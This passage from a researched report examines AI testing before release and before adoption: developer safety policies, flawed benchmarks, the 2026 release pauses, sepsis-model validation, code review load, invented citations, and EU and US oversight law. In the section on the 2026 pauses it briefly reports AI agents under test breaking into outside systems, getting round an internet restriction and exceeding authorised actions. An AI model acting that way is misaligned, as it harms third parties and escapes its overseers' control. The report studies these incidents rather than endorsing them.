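| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
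| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No commitment to delay |

Competition is most likely to lead companies to cut corners in the last situation. The first two commitments also apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. These commitments may therefore rarely force it to wait.

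There is a good argument for making promises to test properly conditional on what rivals do. In Askell and colleagues' example of two companies, testing properly is worthwhile only if the other company is likely enough to do the same. An unconditional promise can put the company that keeps it at a disadvantage, while a conditional one gives rivals a reason to be careful too. But every company can use the condition as an excuse. If each one lowers its standard because another might, standards can fall without any company having been careless first.

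The old pledge may also have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its author's personal views rather than Anthropic's, says the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. The contents page of the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists an appendix on competitors.

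Competition has sometimes also raised standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims that those companies then become more interested in the practice.

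Even so, Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of competitive pressure than the report on OpenAI's testing, because Anthropic itself cites its rivals as a reason. The change concerns Anthropic's promises about future models, though, and does not show that the company has shortened a test.

### Careful tests that still fall behind

A developer can take all the time it planned for testing and still release a model without knowing what it can do. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. If a study takes nine months and a new model appears every three, the results apply to a model that is three versions old. To avoid this, the company would have to hold back each new model until the study of it was complete, a much bigger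 change than no longer rushing tests.

The tests can also be wrong. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models. The model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

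That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. The two faults shift scores in opposite directions, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of each effect. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a related set of longer problems, and again found many faulty ones.

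Mistakes like these matter for safety when a company uses automated scores to decide whether a model needs closer study. Faulty tests could make a dangerous model look less capable than it is and keep its score below the level at which OpenAI considers a deep dive. Running the same tests for another month would not correct that score.

Good tests can become too easy. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completed three of five such tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be from about 15% to 95%.

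New tasks of this length are expensive to make because someone has to do each one by hand to find out how long it takes, and every attempt takes at least two working days. A better test may therefore take longer to build than a better model, even if nobody is trying to release early.

### Were the pauses of 2026 precautions?

In the second half of 2026, several developers delayed training or releases. These delays suggest that competition does not always override caution, but most of them followed incidents or failed tests. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. In some cases, the models had connected to the internet and broken into sites.

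Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents got into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked that pause to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents earlier in the summer.

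Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that were set up wrongly.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that internal tests had shown the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

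| Decision | What led to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | An incident |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | One or more incidents |
| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests | Incidents during testing |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Safety and security concerns, in Zuckerberg's account |
| Anthropic's delay in November | No particular incident, in Amodei's account |

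GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of testing that worked. OpenAI looked for a problem, found it and shelved the planned release, whereas it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its experts' doubts. This contrast does not prove that OpenAI has become more careful in general, because the problem in 2026 was more serious and came after months of public incidents.

Anthropic's halt to outside tests is harder to interpret. Stopping a test that endangers other people is sensible, but it also means less testing unless the company delays releasing its models until the tests resume. Anthropic continued to release new models that autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

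#### Anthropic's delay in November

The decision that looks most like a precaution came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

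Amodei said the delay was not a response to a safety or security problem. Anthropic had also been preparing for a step like this. In September, Amodei had called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly agreed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic was planning to publish a policy on the pace of development by mid-January.

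The September essay followed a summer of incidents, some of them Anthropic's own. The delay can be both a precaution against the next problem and largely a response to earlier ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary. thezvi is more doubtful in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions in ways that outsiders could not easily see.

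*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delays costly, but that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, so one day's rise could have many causes. If investors do reward such delays, a developer loses less from a week of testing than it does in the race models.

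Anthropic plans to review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. Extending it while rivals were releasing new models would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of delay, because by then the company would know more about the customers it was losing.

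## Do organisations test AI systems before depending on them?

Many organisations test AI systems themselves, but often only some of those they use. About seven in ten US hospitals with predictive AI say they check the accuracy of all or most of their models. At a software company that set out to double its engineers' output, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In two well-known cases, lawyers and consultants delivered documents that cited invented sources, which anyone could have caught by looking them up.

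An organisation needs to test an AI system itself even if the developer has tested it carefully, because the organisation's data, users and routines may differ from the developer's. Routines matter even when the system is accurate. If a clinic buys software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, a correct prediction helps only if a receptionist sees it in time to phone the patient.

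### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021.

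*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 stays at one university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of those cases. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Even those figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had already noticed many of the patients it identified. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

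The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis, but a hospital needs help with the patients doctors have missed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A hospital that read only Epic's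 figure would not have known how much it depended on the definition.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and found that it beat the original in all four. They set the alert level separately for each health system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

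| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, are close to the independent ones. But a hospital could not use them to decide where to set the alert. If Michigan copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet its alerts are correct less often than Oregon's, because sepsis is less than a third as common among its patients.

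The last column reflects a limit of the model. Epic advises ignoring scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and some patients already have sepsis by then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

Doctors could see the alerts while Wong and colleagues gathered their data. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A hospital can avoid this problem by first running a model without showing its scores to staff.

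Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, describe a silent test at three hospitals around Boston. They used the standard version of the model, without local adjustment, and the alert level that Epic recommends as a starting point. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the model caught 62% of cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one. When they counted predictions throughout each stay, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience, because the same patient without sepsis can set off the alarm repeatedly.

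Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and modelled an eight-hour pause. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated such a pause, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. This is likely because an early false alarm silences a later true one. Their study is a preprint from one hospital group, and local adjustment would probably improve the results. Still, it shows why a hospital should test the alerts with the settings its staff will use, as well as the underlying scores.

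Wong and colleagues report Epic figures showing that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have found that it works adequately for their patients, since its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. A hospital cannot know where it falls in that range without testing the model locally.

### How many hospitals check their models?

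Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these checks were local and that the hospitals tested accuracy on their own data.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and its 2024 successor. It separated hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some.

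| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Checks after introduction | not asked | 58% | not asked | 79% |

About as many hospitals did some testing in 2024 as in 2023, but those that tested covered more of their models. Nong's figures are close to those for "all or most models" in 2023, so the gap between the 61% and the 82% does not show that testing spread rapidly.

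Hospitals reported these results themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. A careful silent trial and a quick look at last month's predictions could both count as checking accuracy. Respondents were usually chief information officers or people in similar roles, yet 15% did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked them for bias. The survey covered predictive models, so it provides little evidence about how hospitals test LLMs.

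Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had built their own models. This partly reflects the cost of hiring people who can do the work, but a small hospital also has too few patients for a precise test. If it sees 50 sepsis cases in a year and a model catches 30 of them, the true detection rate could be from 46% to 72%. Several similar hospitals could estimate the rate more precisely by pooling their results, though each would still have to check whether the alerts suit its own staff.

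### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration clears most AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective test on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 of the recalls.

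About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recalls, not of devices. Some devices were recalled several times, and only about 3% of all the devices had a recall in their first year. The 43% may also be too high because many of the devices were new. The researchers collected the records in November 2024, so any recall they found for a device cleared that January had to be an early one.

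Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. If 3% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 8% of the others would be. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 devices, also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. The two studies cover mostly the same devices, so their findings are only partly independent.

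The association is consistent with clinical tests finding faults before release, but there are other possible explanations. A company may have tested a device without describing the test in the public summary. Devices that companies test on patients may differ from the rest in ways the adjustment did not account for. A recall can also be a sign of a careful manufacturer, because a fault has to be found before it can lead to a recall.

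Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch faster, and call for further research. Higher sales could also explain the difference, because faults are more likely to be discovered when more hospitals use a device. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

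#### A navigation system for sinus surgery

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in surgery. Its main example was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on the market.

Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to VICE's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea*. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, at least ten of which involved injuries. Many alleged that the system had shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas.

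That is an increase from about two or three reports a year to about 25, but AI did not necessarily cause it. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also lead people to report events they would once have ignored. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes Reuters's caution that such reports "aren't intended to determine causes of medical mishaps". Ajker Patrika's *অপারেশন থিয়েটারে এআই*, a Bengali account of the investigation, adds that Reuters could not independently verify the lawsuits' claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no evidence of a direct link between the device and the injuries.

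Engineers could test whether the AI is at fault by measuring how far the displayed position is from the true one on the same model skull, with the machine learning switched on and then off. Investigators would also need to know whether the camera image, or anything else the surgeon could see, contradicted the display, because following the display could count as automation bias only if something did.

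### When a company doubles its output

Pressure to adopt AI can also weaken the checks an organisation already has. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product.

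*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times as many. The typical change also grew, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target.

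The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows the effect per 100 pull requests the company had at the start, calculated from the rates that He and colleagues report.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
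| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. How much protection was lost depends on how many faults the AI reviewers catch, which the study did not measure.

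#### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures suggest that the company did not add a lot of obviously faulty code to its product, but they provide little evidence of how well anyone checked the code.

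Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers reject eight of the faulty changes, so the team merges 92. It later notices one of the two remaining faults and reverts that change. If the reviewers instead approve everything, the team merges all 100 changes and, because few people read the code any more, again notices and reverts only one faulty change. The merge rate has gone up and the revert rate is still about 1%, but nine faults remain in the product instead of one.

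He and his colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. But bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. Examining later product failures, or having experts re-examine a random sample of changes that reviewers approved without comment, would give a better answer.

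Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after review began. The more likely problem is that reviewers had less time for everything, so each careful check took time from other work that was waiting.

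The mandate may have had little direct effect, because output rose mainly when individual developers began using AI and as they used it more. But the mandate's target was based on merged changes, and careful reviews did not count towards it. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so few other companies are likely to have seen such a large increase in code to review.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific people whose AI changes go unreviewed can produce such a gap even if most of their colleagues review both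 kinds of change at the same rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in the open-source projects it covered closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code got such changes approved faster than core members did, although they probably knew the code less well.

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had responded to the problem by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This makes someone clearly responsible, but it does not create more time for review. At the rate He and colleagues reported for one company, ten engineers would produce about 440 changes a month. Spending 15 minutes on each would take a senior engineer 110 hours, about two-thirds of a working month. If the company does not free up that time, the senior engineer may approve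 changes without reading them.

### Invented sources in court and in government

Sometimes people skip a check that is much simpler than a code review. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used the chatbot for research and asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations.

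The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the court ordered copies. The claimant's lawyers then submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The other side and the court wasted hours on decisions that did not exist before the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers could have caught the problem by looking up each decision in a legal database before filing. Asking ChatGPT again was no substitute, because that meant relying on the same system that had produced the answer.

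Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries. The New York case was therefore one of many, but the total can't be used to estimate how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and the database can include only inventions that somebody noticed.

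Deloitte made a similar mistake in a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which paid about A$440,000 for it. The report reviewed the system that penalises people on benefits for not meeting their obligations. After the department published it in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. A corrected version that October removed these references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that the team had used an LLM. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

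Two checks had failed before Rudge read the report. Deloitte should have traced every reference and quotation to its source before delivering the report, and the department could have checked a sample of them before publishing it. If one in ten references is invented, looking up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. This check would take an official an hour or two, but it would not catch real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for, because finding those requires reading the sources.

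## Can laws requiring tests and human review prevent the harm?

Laws requiring tests and human review can prevent some of the harm, but the existing ones leave large gaps. Requiring a person to oversee an AI system reduces errors only if that person catches them, and the EU's AI Act sets no minimum for how many must be caught. Requiring tests discourages early release if a company cannot sell its product until the product passes, or if breaking the rule costs more than waiting. The United States blocks the sale of many medical devices until a regulator has cleared them, but the newer rules for its most advanced AI models rely on published promises, audits and small fines.

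### What the EU requires of human oversight

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The classification depends on how an organisation uses the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* distinguishes a chatbot that answers employees' general questions from a system that ranks job applicants. A council's chatbot would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only answered questions about housing benefit, but not if it decided who received the benefit.

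Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
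- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. Vicente and Matute's warnings cut errors on an easy task, so telling overseers about the bias may help. But a developer could comply with this part of the article by adding a paragraph to the manual, and nobody would know whether it had any effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this awareness requirement and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between developers and adopters.

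Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. An adopter may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person accepts 80% of wrong matches and they judge independently, both will accept 64% of them, so the second check reduces accepted errors by 16 percentage points. The reduction may be much smaller because both people will tend to accept a wrong match that closely resembles the right person.

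The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out adopters' own duties. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Larger companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

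Article 26 does not mention how much time overseers should have, though a regulator could treat time as part of the "necessary support". The article also does not require an adopter to find out how many errors its overseers catch. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not how long that person has to review each decision.

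### The delay to 2027 and 2028

In December 2026, neither article applied yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. The new date for systems built into products is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the change covers the part of the Act that contains both articles.

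The main argument for the delay is that developers did not yet have the technical standards explaining how to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the new dates give the EU's standards committee time to publish those standards. Without them, a company might spend a year building controls and then have to rebuild them.

The delay also means that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for protection from badly overseen systems. Companies that prepared for the original date have spent money that their slower rivals have not, and some may now expect another postponement.

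The argument about standards is weaker for adopters. A bank can train its loan officers, let them overrule the system and keep six months of logs without waiting for a European standard. But it must also follow the developer's instructions, which may be incomplete until the developer knows what the standard will require.

The European Commission first proposed a more flexible delay, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Under the final law, the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

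Data Protection Report notes that developers and adopters must already take measures to help their staff understand AI. As part of these measures, an employer could let staff practise on cases where the system is wrong.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that oversight rules can make things worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. His argument has four steps:

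1. Governments want to use algorithms that can make serious mistakes, and they rely on human oversight to make this acceptable.
2. Oversight can do this only if people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The rules therefore give false reassurance. Agencies adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

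The hypothetical reviewer from the start of the report shows how this could happen even if oversight prevents some errors. A system that is right 70% of the time makes 300 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer reduces them to 259. But officials working without the system would make only 200. If a council adopts the system because the law guarantees human review, the rule has led to 59 extra errors.

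If the council would have used the system anyway, with nobody checking, the rule prevents 41 errors. Whether the rule helps overall therefore depends on how many councils adopt the system only because of the rule. In this example, the rule does more harm than good if those councils make up more than 41% of all the councils that use the system.

This makes the last step the hardest to prove. Researchers would have to show that agencies adopted poor algorithms because oversight rules made the algorithms look safe. They could compare similar agencies with and without such a rule to see whether those with the rule bought systems that performed worse in tests.

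The evidence for Green's doubts about human ability is better, but mixed. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, from The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Doctors with AI training followed many planted errors, but in Ankara, wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced radiology residents. The evidence shows that legislators cannot assume people will oversee an algorithm well, though it does not show that people never can. In most of the policies Green criticises, the safeguard depends entirely on people doing this well.

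### The nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person closest to an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for its failure even if they had little control over it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted.

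Newspapers blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. An inquiry that examined only the operators' mistakes would have left the control room's misleading display in place for later operators.

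Blame is harder to divide when the overseer was also careless. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

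Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish the overseer's fault from the organisation's. A person who fails to look at easily available evidence may be negligent, but someone with an impossible workload is not. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets from an AI system called Lavender, sometimes after only a few seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the wrongful deaths were due to misuse of the system, not automation bias.

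Article 26 could shift blame toward either the overseer or the adopter. It requires the adopter to name an overseer, whom others can blame after a failure. But it also requires the adopter to give that person training, authority and support, so an investigator can ask whether the adopter did so. Who gets blamed will depend on how often regulators ask that question.

### When human review can work

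Supporters of human review can reply that the rules fail because organisations give reviewers an impossible job. Review is more likely to work when people have enough time, see evidence besides the AI's answer, can overrule it without being punished, and later learn whether they were right. The Straits Times cites airline pilots, who learn how their automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. The gains from money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment also give this view limited support.

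Enough time is often the most expensive of these conditions to meet. An official with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official can check only 21 a day. The agency then has to hire almost three times as many officials or choose which cases to check. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar point about real overseers' tight schedules and long lists of cases.

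Spatola wants governments to test whether users can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether the job leaves them time to look for them. He also recommends training people both in how they make decisions and in how to use the tool. These proposals give an agency a way to check the reply to Green.

An agency could randomly assign ordinary cases to an official alone, the system alone, or an official using the system. Specialists would then determine the correct answers and count the errors in each group, including those where the official overruled a correct output. If the official and the system together make more errors than either alone, the arrangement has failed, even if the official appears careful. The agency may still want a person involved for other reasons, such as hearing an appeal, but it should not claim that the person makes the decisions more accurate.

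Real errors may be too rare for a quick test. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, officials would have to handle about 2,500 cases to encounter 50 errors. The agency could instead plant 50 known errors over several months and remove them before they affect anyone. If officials caught 40, their true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. A second test a year later would show whether they were still checking. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's own, for the same reason as in the trial of the traffic light for doctors.

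### Who tests, and against what standard?

Testing rules apply earlier, to the system and its developer, before or soon after release. The table compares four approaches in the United States.

| Rule | Who tests or checks | Standard | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clearance of medical devices, known as 510(k) | The manufacturer tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results | As safe and effective as a similar device already on sale | Before sale | The device cannot legally go on sale, and the FDA can have it seized |
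| California's law on advanced AI | The developer | The developer's own published safety framework | Report due before each release, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer tests, and an independent auditor checks compliance | The law and the developer's own framework | Audits every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | The company, with an outside auditor | Internal controls | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None in law |

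Of these rules, only medical device clearance can keep a product off the market until a regulator is satisfied. But the regulator only compares the product with an older device, so a manufacturer can often get clearance without a new trial on patients. Lee and colleagues linked missing clinical validation to more recalls. Clearance also does not replace a hospital's own tests.

#### The audit law in Illinois

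In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when it passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The audit rule covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York already had similar laws, but neither required an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

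The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe every important way the developer has departed from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

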